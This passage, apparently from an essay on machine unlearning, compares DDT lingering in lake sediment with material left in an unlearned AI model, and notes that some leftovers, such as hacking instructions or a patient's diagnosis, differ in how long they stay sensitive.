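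DDT in lake sediment declines over time, though slowly, and fresh mud can bury what remains. An unlearned model stored for thirty years, by contrast, will contain exactly as much of the removed material as it does today, and retraining it to recover that material will probably be cheaper.

Some leftovers will matter less over time. Instructions for breaking into a computer system stop being useful once everyone has fixed the flaw, and a rare skill may become common. A patient's diagnosis, however, could stay sensitive for the rest of their life.
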